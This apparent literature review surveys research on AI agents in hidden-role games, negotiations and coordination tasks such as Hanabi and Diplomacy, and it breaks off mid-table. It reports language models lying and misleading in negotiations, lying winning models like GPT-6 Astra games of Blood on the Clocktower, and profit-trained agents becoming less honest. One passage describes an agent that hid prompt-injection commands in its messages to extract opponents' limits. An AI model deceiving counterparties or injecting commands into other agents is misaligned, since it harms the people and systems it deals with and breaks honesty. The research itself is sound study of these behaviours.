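Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 games played by people. Another language model read each transcript up to a certain day and predicted which two players were mafia. It got at least one right in 52.3 per cent of the AI transcripts and 58.6 per cent of the human ones. Random guesses would have scored 37.8 and 40.3 per cent.

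Kao and colleagues measured how well players hid their role from one particular language model, which is narrower than skill at lying. They conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the gap is small enough to be chance, and it reversed in the few games that reached a fourth day. The AI players also wrote about 110 words per message, compared with six for people, so the detector's input was very different for the two groups. The study counts everything a mafia player says as a lie, including true remarks about who voted for whom.

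Cui and colleagues looked for verbal signs of the werewolf role in 150 Chinese-language games among 12 models. They compared ordinary werewolves only with ordinary villagers, because players with special roles have different things to talk about. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and more expressing uncertainty. They also seemed more emotional, but that result depended almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

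Five language models tried to tell the two roles apart from a single statement. They were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so their verdicts are only weak evidence. If a judge is right 65 per cent of the time for each role, its verdict of "werewolf" should raise a one-in-three chance that the speaker is a werewolf to just under one half.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies how agents mislead in a text version of *Among Us*. Crewmates on a ship do tasks while hidden impostors try to kill them, and the survivors meet to vote on whom to throw out. In 1,100 games among copies of Llama 3.2, impostors seldom lied outright. They mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers that they could later defend. An impostor who had just killed someone in Storage might say "I was moving around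 that side of the ship" instead of inventing an alibi.

Impostors misled more when other players pressured them, but misleading more was not reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the impostors' vagueness to a conflict between training for factual accuracy and playing a role that requires deception. A weak model might also be vague because it cannot keep track of a detailed false story.

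That second explanation fits what Bauer (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority tries to stop a secret group of fascists from passing their policies and bringing their leader to power. Models playing fascists often gave away hidden information, and their games were about 40 per cent shorter than human ones. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not help. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the votes of expert human players 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for simple rule-based bots. Bauer concludes that language models remain ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns.

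That conclusion no longer holds for newer models. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran a tournament of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate game in which a Demon secretly kills a player each night and the players vote each day on whom to execute. He ranked the models from 386 games, each between a good team made up of copies of one model and an evil team made up of copies of another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 430 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that Astra should win about 92 per cent of games between them.

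The rating combines play on both teams, so it does not separate better lying from better detection of lies. The lying is easier to see in individual games. In one, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. One of its evil teammates privately offered to be the player it accused, since his power would keep working after he died. The good players executed him, and one of them then used a genuine ability to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table and won.

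The good players reasoned much as Eve did. A correct accusation is good evidence of honesty if evil players rarely expose a teammate, and the evil team exploited that assumption. In another game, an evil player joined the calls to execute her own team's Demon, knowing she would inherit the role. She also persuaded the others that if the game continued after that, they should execute the Saint, a good player whose execution would make the evil team win. Copies of one model may find such coordination easier than a person and an AI would. Patel chose these plays because they were impressive, so they do not show how often such schemes work.

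The mixed-population studies above all predate Astra, so their evidence that people detect lies by AI agents may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Trust after an AI player has fooled someone

None of these experiments shows how being fooled by an AI player changes a person's trust in it. Rahimirad and colleagues asked people about their teammates and opponents, but the AI agents never played Evil. Eckhaus and colleagues revealed which player was the AI and then asked how human it had seemed and how relevant and well timed its messages were. Xu and colleagues had each person play ten games in a row, so they could have compared how people voted before and after an agent misled them, but they used the games to compare win rates.

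Two related papers leave open whether people will rely on an AI agent again after it deceives them in a game. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) examines reputation over repeated games of Avalon, but all the players are AI agents. *When AI Deceives* (2026) examines how perceived AI deception affects player ratings in role-playing games, but those ratings need not match people's willingness to rely on the same agent again.

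A person who has seen an agent lie fluently as a werewolf should give less weight to its claims of innocence in the next game, because the agent can make them convincingly in either role. The same reasoning would not justify ignoring the agent's hints in Hanabi, where the agent has nothing to gain by misleading a partner.

An experiment could measure how being fooled by an agent in a hidden-role game affects people's later trust in it. People would play a round of Werewolf in which the agent fooled some of them and played honestly with others, and then play a trust game with the agent. The experiment would also need a comparison group fooled by a human player, since people are wary of anyone who has just lied to them successfully.

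## Honesty about preferences and limits in negotiation

A negotiator can keep her limit private without lying. A seller who would take 60 for a bicycle can refuse to name her lowest price or ask for 90, whereas a werewolf in the game Werewolf has to lie to stay in the game. It is therefore harder to attribute an agent's lies to the rules in a negotiation than in Werewolf. Lies are also easier to check than in Diplomacy, because experimenters usually assign each side its preferences and limits and can compare a player's claims with its instructions.

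### What a negotiator can hide

Negotiators usually have private information about how much they value each item, the worst price they would accept and what they will do if the talks fail. The worst acceptable price is called the reservation price, and the best fallback is called the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The BATNA normally determines the reservation price. For example, a seller who already has an offer of 60 for her bicycle has no reason to accept less from someone else.

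*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures each side's surplus, which is the value of the deal to that side minus the value of its fallback. The two surpluses add up to the "pie". If the seller will accept no less than 60, the buyer will pay no more than 100 and they agree on 85, the seller gains 25 and the buyer 15, so the seller gets 62.5 per cent of the pie.

A seller who keeps quiet about her limit is concealing it. If she asks for 95 or pretends to walk away, she is bluffing, because she makes her position look stronger than it is without stating anything false. If she says someone offered her 80 this morning when nobody did, she is making a false statement of fact. Many negotiators would also call it a bluff if she said "I can't go below 80" when she could, but Zhu and colleagues count false statements about one's own limit as lies. Any of these tactics could also count as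 deception under the functional definition Park's group uses.

Preferences are harder to check than prices, and a negotiator can gain by pretending to want something worthless. Suppose Maya and Tom have to divide four books and a hat, and each knows only their own values:

| | Each book | Hat | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's true values | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Maya's claimed values | 2 | 4 | 12 |
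| Tom's true values | 1 | 8 | 12 |

Maya and Tom agree to look for a split that gives them equal points. If both are honest, Maya takes three books and Tom takes the hat and one book, for 9 points each. If Maya pretends to want the hat, she can offer to give it up in return for all four books. By her claimed values, this deal is equal, with 8 points each. In fact, she gets 12 points, and Tom gets 8 instead of 9.

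Maya could achieve much the same without a false statement by asking for the hat in her first offer and reluctantly dropping it later. Either way, if Tom doesn't care about the hat, he might give it to her as her share and keep the books.

### An agent that feigned interest

An AI agent was already using this tactic in 2017. Mike Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, helped build it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 text negotiations between people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They trained neural networks to imitate what the people wrote and agreed to, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for getting good deals. They alternated this with more imitation training to keep the agents' English intelligible.

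The agents trained with reinforcement learning did better in negotiations with people than those that had only learned to imitate. Lewis and colleagues also found cases in which an agent feigned interest in something worthless to it so that it could later "compromise" by conceding it.

They report instances of this but not how often it happened. People use the same trick, so the agent may have learned it from the human dialogues. But reinforcement learning would have favoured the trick wherever it led to better deals, an incentive that Cicero's language model never had.

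### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* includes much more realistic negotiations, adapted from MBA courses. Thirteen language models negotiated with copies of themselves and with each other, producing more than 25,000 transcripts. Students who had just taken a negotiation course at an American business school took part in 167 sessions, 23 with one another and 144 with OpenAI's GPT-5. The students who faced GPT-5 knew they were bargaining with an AI, and that knowledge can change how people bargain.

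Zhu and colleagues analysed two negotiations between students and GPT-5, using balanced samples of the sessions that ended in a deal:

| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues to settle | Price only | Seven |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Sessions analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Students' share of the pie | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's share | 60.3% | 46.2% |

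GPT-5 clearly did better than the students on price. In half of these sessions, extra software kept private notes on the other side's priorities and planned each round, but GPT-5 also won the larger share without it. The difference in the job negotiation could be due to chance (p = 0.27), even though the students had just been coached on this type of negotiation.

In the price negotiation, the students were always the sellers, and the instructions may have favored the buyer. Without games between two students, there is no way to tell how much of GPT-5's advantage came from its role. The job negotiation avoids this problem because the students played both roles equally often.

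In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 per cent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 per cent. A high score requires each side to find out what the other cares about, so an agent that conceals everything will tend to do badly.

### Counting lies and broken instructions

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to count lies in the negotiations between models. They gave it each transcript without the models' names, along with both sides' private instructions. They prompted it to count invented facts, such as a boss who had supposedly refused a request, and false claims about the speaker's own fallback, limits or rules. They told it not to count opinions, vague remarks such as "budget is tight", unrealistic offers or mistakes in arithmetic. The count therefore excludes pure bluffs and concealment.

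The lie rate, or number of lies per message, was 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro, which is about two lies in a five-message negotiation. It was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.23 for GPT-5, 0.11 for Grok 4 and 0.06 for Grok 3 Mini.

The same model could lie much more often in one kind of negotiation than in another. OpenAI's o4-mini told 0.06 lies per message when negotiating several issues and 0.47 when negotiating only a price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies more on claims nobody can check, such as a rival quote. But Gemini 3 Pro lied more when negotiating several issues, with 0.48 lies per message compared with 0.24 on price alone.

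Lying seems to have helped agents slightly. In 3,270 deals on several issues, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3 percentage points more of the pie, after allowing for which models were playing. A gap of one lie per message is very large, and a more typical gap of 0.2 would be worth about 0.6 points. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not instruct agents to lie more or less.

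The counts are uncertain. Two people independently checked 96 transcripts, and GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.76 with their average, which is respectable given that the two people's counts correlated at only 0.64 with each other. But when eight language models judged all the transcripts, they agreed only weakly, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing each judge's verdicts on its own model family barely changed the ranking, so the broad differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

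The researchers measured how well agents followed instructions separately, mainly by checking whether they recorded the final deal in exactly the required format. Most models did so almost every time, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 68 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 62 per cent, often because they added an explanation to an otherwise correct record. The researchers also checked whether agents accepted deals worse than their fallback. The two Claude models never did, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did in 5 per cent of cases.

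These failures have little to do with honesty. GPT-5.2 always used the right format but lied in about a third of its messages. But for the company deploying the agent, a model that accepts a deal below the company's limit may be a bigger problem than one that exaggerates.

### Misleading sellers and trusting buyers

A lie does more damage if the other side believes it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured both honesty and credulity in games played only by AI agents. A buyer and a seller bargained over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. As soon as the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint.

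In some games, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's. GPT-5.2 rated the informed agent's honesty about its own reservation price from 0 to 4, where 0 means lying outright, 1 means misleading with technically true statements, 2 means withholding information without lying, and higher scores mean volunteering the truth. It also rated the uninformed agent's credulity, where 0 means ignoring the other side's claims, 2 means weighing them critically, and 4 means trusting them completely.

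Averaged over games with an informed seller and games with an informed buyer, the results were as follows:

| | Honesty of informed agent | Credulity of uninformed agent | Uninformed agent's share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 61% |

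The informed agents seldom lied outright, but they often misled the other side instead of just keeping their limits secret. For example, one seller with a limit of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were somewhat too trusting. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents became more sceptical, and sellers were less honest than buyers in all five models.

The uninformed side got most of the gain, although game theory predicts that the informed side should. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $1.40 for the rice and a buyer would pay up to $2.60, so that a price of $2.00 would split the gain equally. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles and only the seller informed, the average result corresponds to a price of about $1.75, which favours the uninformed buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agents set ambitious prices and the informed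 agents gave way. Elsewhere they attribute the uneven prices to dishonest informed agents and credulous uninformed ones, but that would have favoured the informed side. The uninformed agents evidently lost little by believing misleading claims here, but a person might lose more to an agent that knows how to use its information.

Training for profit made the agents stronger negotiators but less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the possible gain. The reward included no term for deception. When they trained only the buyer, the price moved in its favour by 45 per cent of the possible gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training only the seller reduced its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. This is much stronger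 evidence than the examples from 2017, because the study compared the same model before and after training.

Training both sides together helped the sellers at the buyers' expense in most conditions. The agents also made fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was possible.

### The same total from different trades

People and language models can earn similar amounts while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips with each other in groups of three. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models, each made up of copies of a single model.

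Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, both gain when the first trades it to the second for a green chip. Each player made three proposals, so each game had nine, and the people received their gains in real money.

In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other players often rejected them. GPT-4o made more generous offers, which its copies usually accepted. Both kinds of group had nine proposals, so GPT-4o completed more trades for a similar total gain, and each trade must have produced less on average.

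The similar totals therefore don't show how a mixed group would do. A generous model gets generous offers back from copies of itself, but a person might accept its concessions and offer less in return.

Players could not write messages in this game, so they could not lie in words, and the study did not measure honesty. Their trades still revealed information, since someone who offers one green chip for one blue chip presumably values blue at more than $0.50. Qian and colleagues also programmed agents to make such inferences from each acceptance and rejection, and these agents did best, achieving up to 80 per cent of the possible gain. The agents assumed that every player accepts any trade that brings an immediate profit and rejects the rest. A player could exploit this assumption by rejecting a good offer to make a chip seem less valuable to them, much as Maya pretended to want the hat.

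### What warmth and dominance did

Negotiators who seem friendly may win trust more easily, whether or not they are honest. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over a chair, a rental agreement and a job. Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

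Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents and left their counterparts more satisfied. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall, though they earned fewer points per completed deal. For example, a warm agent that closed nine out of ten deals for 5 points each would earn 45 points, while a cold agent that closed six for 6 points each would earn 36. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they reached but created less value for the two sides together.

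Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure whether the agents told the truth, and a warm agent can still lie. Their results on deals and points come from games between AI agents, so they do not show that warmth would work equally well on people. The researchers also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, and these people's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those given by AI agents.

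The agent that claimed the most value did so through prompt injection, not warmth or better arguments. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal the worst deal they would accept, then rejected any offer less favourable to itself. Its counterparts' satisfaction was among the lowest 4 per cent in the competition. An agent gains little by concealing its limit if an opponent can extract it, though a human negotiator would be unlikely to fall for the same trick.

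### Whether the agents were more honest than people

There is no good evidence that AI agents are more or less honest than people when they negotiate under the same incentives. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison. It compares earlier negotiations between people over a house with negotiations over the same sale between copies of the same model, using four small OpenAI models. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000.

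People invented an alternative offer 3 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for o4-mini and 5 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano. The other two models did so less often than people. These differences are small, the tactic is rare, and the figures depend on labels from another language model that agreed only moderately well with human reviewers.

The models also made the opposite error. Sellers built on several of them often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits, while the models' typical prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The owner of the house would object to such candor, even if the buyer appreciated it. An agent that negotiates for someone has to be trustworthy to its client as well as honest with the other side, and it can be either without being both.

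*PieArena* comes closer to a proper comparison, since its students and GPT-5 negotiated with each other and both sides had private instructions. But its published lie rates cover only the games between models. Running the same judge on the 144 sessions with students would show whether the students or GPT-5 lied more.

Even that would not give them quite the same incentives. The students expected feedback on their negotiations and had to write about them for the course, which might discourage lying. They could also win $200 in a lottery for completing a deal, whatever its terms, so they had little financial reason to bluff for a better price. A fairer test would pay students according to their share of the gains from the deal. It would also assign some of them to negotiate with other students, to test whether people lie more to a machine than to each other.

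## Conventions and whether AI agents learned human ones

Players can fail to cooperate even when nobody lies and everyone wants the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, but they will collide if one keeps to her left and the other to his right. They need a convention, such as driving on the left in Britain or on the right in France. Either rule works as long as everyone in the country follows it.

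Agents trained in self-play also develop conventions, but they share them only with copies of themselves. Bard and colleagues point out that these agents do not store conventions as explicit rules, so "convention" is shorthand for regularities in how they act.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two strangers who cannot talk each pull one of the same ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9.

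In self-play, an agent makes both players' choices during training and settles at random on one of the levers that pay 1. Suppose one laboratory's agent settles on the third lever and another's on the seventh. Each agent gets 1 with its own copy and nothing with the other agent. Two agents trained separately will match one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11.

If both players had chosen the lever that pays 0.9, they would have received 0.9 every time. It is the only lever a player can single out without a prior agreement, because the other nine are interchangeable. Agents trained by self-play avoid it because they can coordinate perfectly with their training partners, so they have no reason to accept less than 1.

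This reasoning assumes that the levers have no labels or positions that both players can use. People usually have some shared background that helps them coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York should meet, and a famous landmark is a better guess than a random street corner. Two people facing a row of levers might likewise both pull the one on the far left. The 0.9 lever is therefore the right choice for two programs that reason only from the payoffs, but not necessarily for a program paired with a person.

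### One hint, two readings

Hanabi leaves much more room for private conventions, because a hint can stand for almost any instruction. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, which was a leading self-play method at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 with one another.

In one of the mismatched pairs, an agent used a hint about a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took it as an instruction to play its second card. Neither meaning has anything to do with the colour. Either would have worked between two copies of the same agent, but in this pair the misunderstanding could lose the team a life.

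Players can also build one convention on top of another. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes partners who point out colours only on playable cards, so that "green" means "green and playable". If a player then doesn't play her green card, she may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

### Training agents for strangers

Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for playing well with a new partner from the first game, without any chance to agree on conventions. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the goal of self-play. It looks for the policy π that maximises

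E[*J*(π, φ(π))]

where *J* is the team's average score and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. E is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. A policy of pulling the third lever then matches its relabelled copy only one time in nine and scores 0.11. A policy of pulling the 0.9 lever always scores 0.9, because no relabelling can move that lever.

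In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable but the numbers are not, since every stack must run from 1 to 5. Other-play therefore shuffles the colours differently for each copy of the agent during training, so a hint that one copy gives as "red" may reach the other as "blue". A code in which red means "discard your first card" stops working, and the agent has to find a convention that doesn't depend on specific colours. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Without other-play, an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable raised it to 17.65. Using both raised it to 22.07.

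Shuffling the colours does not remove every private convention. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which survived the shuffling because it did not depend on which colour was named.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and each played one game with the other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent for teams with the self-play bot. The researchers let teams that lost all their lives keep their points, whereas the standard rules give them zero. In games played with the same deck, the other-play bot did better than the self-play bot in 15 cases, worse in three and equally well in two.

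Other-play requires researchers to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid this by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the one below it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) applies other-play with a wider set of learned transformations, including some that are not simple relabellings.

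In off-belief learning, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if the partner had acted at random. From a hint that a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green but infers nothing about why its partner gave the hint. The agent also assumes that both players will act sensibly from now on, so it still has a reason to give useful hints.

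In one small example game, Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, but he can also decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Alice can switch on a light, which doesn't change the score, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. She can also end the game and take 1 point.

Agents trained in self-play used the light as a code. Half of them used "on" for one animal and half for the other, so pairs of agents that had not trained together got 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the rest of the time. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn nothing on average, so he would take the 0.5 points instead. Alice does better by removing the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any partner who reasons this way.

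An agent that ignores its partner's reasons misses useful information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process. The level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. Since level 1 agents tend to give hints about useful cards, a level 2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Conventions return gradually, but separately trained agents should arrive at the same ones because they all start from random play.

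The researchers tested these agents with other AI agents, including a bot that imitated human players. No people took part.

| Training method | With copies of itself | With separately trained agents | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

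The level 1 agents scored almost 21 points with essentially no conventions. They also did better than the other-play agents when paired with the human-like bot, although the other-play agents scored higher with each other. Evidently, agents can coordinate well with unfamiliar agents of the same kind without coordinating well with people.

The third approach uses records of human games. A program can learn conventions by imitating people, but if it only imitates, it can fail in positions that its examples did not cover. Researchers therefore often add reinforcement learning or planning and penalize the agent for straying from human play, as Cicero's developers did.

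### The partner people preferred

People do not necessarily like playing with an agent that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play with two AI partners. One was the other-play agent, which had the best published results of any learned agent when playing with unfamiliar partners. The other was SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer, including common human conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it.

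Each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other, and the researchers balanced the order. In this single-blind study, participants knew they were playing with AI agents but not which was which. After each game, they rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.71), but with so few people, this does not prove that the agents were equally good.

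In the direct comparison, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about the quality of the partner. They preferred playing with it, trusted and understood it more, and felt that it understood them better. They also rated it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

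Three participants scored 24 points in at least one game with the other-play agent, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated their own experience highly gave the other-play agent much lower marks than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. They also note that other-play assumes a partner who was trained for the same purpose. Human players, by contrast, often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong.

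The study compared only two agents, which differed in much more than their conventions, so it cannot show that conventions caused the preference. In a larger experiment with eight bots, published by Siu and colleagues in 2025, the three trained by off-belief learning were among the highest rated, which shows that people do not dislike agents simply for being learned.

Participants in the 2025 study rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly. The paper describes this as largely consistent with the 2021 study, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. A different mix of players could explain the change, since novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents similarly.

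The team's score again predicted people's opinions poorly. Its correlation with their ratings of the bot's teamwork was 0.35, or 0.20 without a bot that moved at random. With that bot excluded, two measures from games between AI agents had higher correlations. The correlation was 0.30 for the variety of a bot's actions and 0.33 for how strongly its partner's next action depended on the bot's action. These differences are modest, and only seven bots remained, so a measure could do well by happening to rank a few of them as people did.

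Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button to flag a bot's move as questionable. Of the card plays they flagged, 43 per cent were ones the bot should have known would fail. Bots that more often discarded cards they knew to be playable also had lower ratings. The researchers calculate that a rise of one percentage point in such discards goes with a drop of 9 points on their 35-point teamwork scale. But apart from the random bot, no bot did this in more than about 0.5 per cent of its actions, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

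### Stand-ins for human players

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) instead uses AI agents that imitate human Hanabi players as test partners, so no people play in the challenge itself.

The team trained the stand-ins on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where many players follow a published system called the H-Group conventions. The stand-ins first learned to imitate these players, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated play. In two-player games, the self-play stage raised their average score with copies of themselves by 3 to 4 points, to almost 23. In games they had not seen, their favoured move matched the human player's 63 per cent of the time. A position often allows several sensible moves,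 so a mismatch does not necessarily mean the stand-in chose badly.

Entrants may train on only 3,079 of the human games, 1,858 of them with two players. The team keeps the rest private and runs the stand-ins on its own server. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single evaluation of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the stand-ins.

The researchers published these initial results for two-player games:

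| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Trained to play well with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | No Hanabi-specific training | 9.91 |
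| DeepSeek-R1, told only the state of the game | No Hanabi-specific training | 5.43 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |

The best agent had never seen a human game. It had worked out sensible conventions from the rules, and the methods the researchers tried could not learn enough from 1,858 games to beat it. Human data can still help, since the second method in the table reached 22.59 when the researchers gave it the full dataset.

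DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its score when its prompt explained the conventions, so part of its difficulty was not knowing them. In three-player games it averaged 14.62 with the explanation, more than any other entrant limited to the small dataset, but that comparison did not include off-belief learning. The researchers tested R1 on only 100 games per setting, and the model dates from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current language models.

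Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to play with the stand-ins to confirm that the stand-ins behave like human partners. The stand-ins also represent only one community, whose conventions are unusually elaborate. An agent that does well with them has shown that it plays well with experienced hanab.live players, but a family playing at home might find its moves baffling.

### Measuring what a hint conveys

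Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, try to measure how much players' choices reveal beyond the literal content of hints. For every card that someone played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the hints and the cards the player could see. They then subtracted the share of plays that actually failed:

Convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

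Suppose hints have told a player that one of her cards is red or blue and is not a 1. Eight of the cards she cannot see fit that description, and three of those are playable now. Based on the hints alone, playing the card has a 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, chance of failure. If players in such situations fail only 10 per cent of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points, and they must be using something besides the literal content of the hints.

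Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to recorded games between people on hanab.live and to an older set of 2,040 games in which 228 people each played with one or more of three rule-based agents. Two of these agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints by considering how the person will interpret them. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without considering this. The researchers also simulated games between other rule-based agents.

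| Who played the card, and with whom | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, with another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Person, with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Person, with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Person, with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agent, with another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The gap between the rule-based agents is close to zero, mostly because they made safe plays. In 82 per cent of their plays, the literal information already guaranteed success, which left no room for a gap. Agents trained by off-belief learning took more risks, and when they played with copies of themselves, their gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. AI agents can therefore rely on implied meanings about as heavily as people do, though this does not show that they use the same implied meanings as people.

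People sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed to. When two people played together, such cards failed 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent predicted from the literal information. When people played with the AI partners, they failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 72 per cent. These plays made up only about 5 per cent of the total, and the players on hanab.live were probably more skilled. Still, the result is consistent with people drawing conclusions from an AI partner's silence that its rules did not support.

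### Diplomacy without messages

Players can have conventions even when they cannot send messages. In gunboat, a version of Diplomacy, players communicate only through their moves. For example, supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking is an offer of friendship, though the offer is not always sincere.

DORA, the self-play agent that had done poorly among several humans, learned no-press Diplomacy without any human data. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it settled into a stable way of playing radically different from that of agents trained on human games. A single human-trained agent lost badly among copies of DORA, and a single DORA did no better than average among human-trained agents.

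In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then tested DORA and two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, in games with people. Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with six humans and one AI agent. The players knew that every game included an AI but not which country it controlled.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
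|---|---|---|
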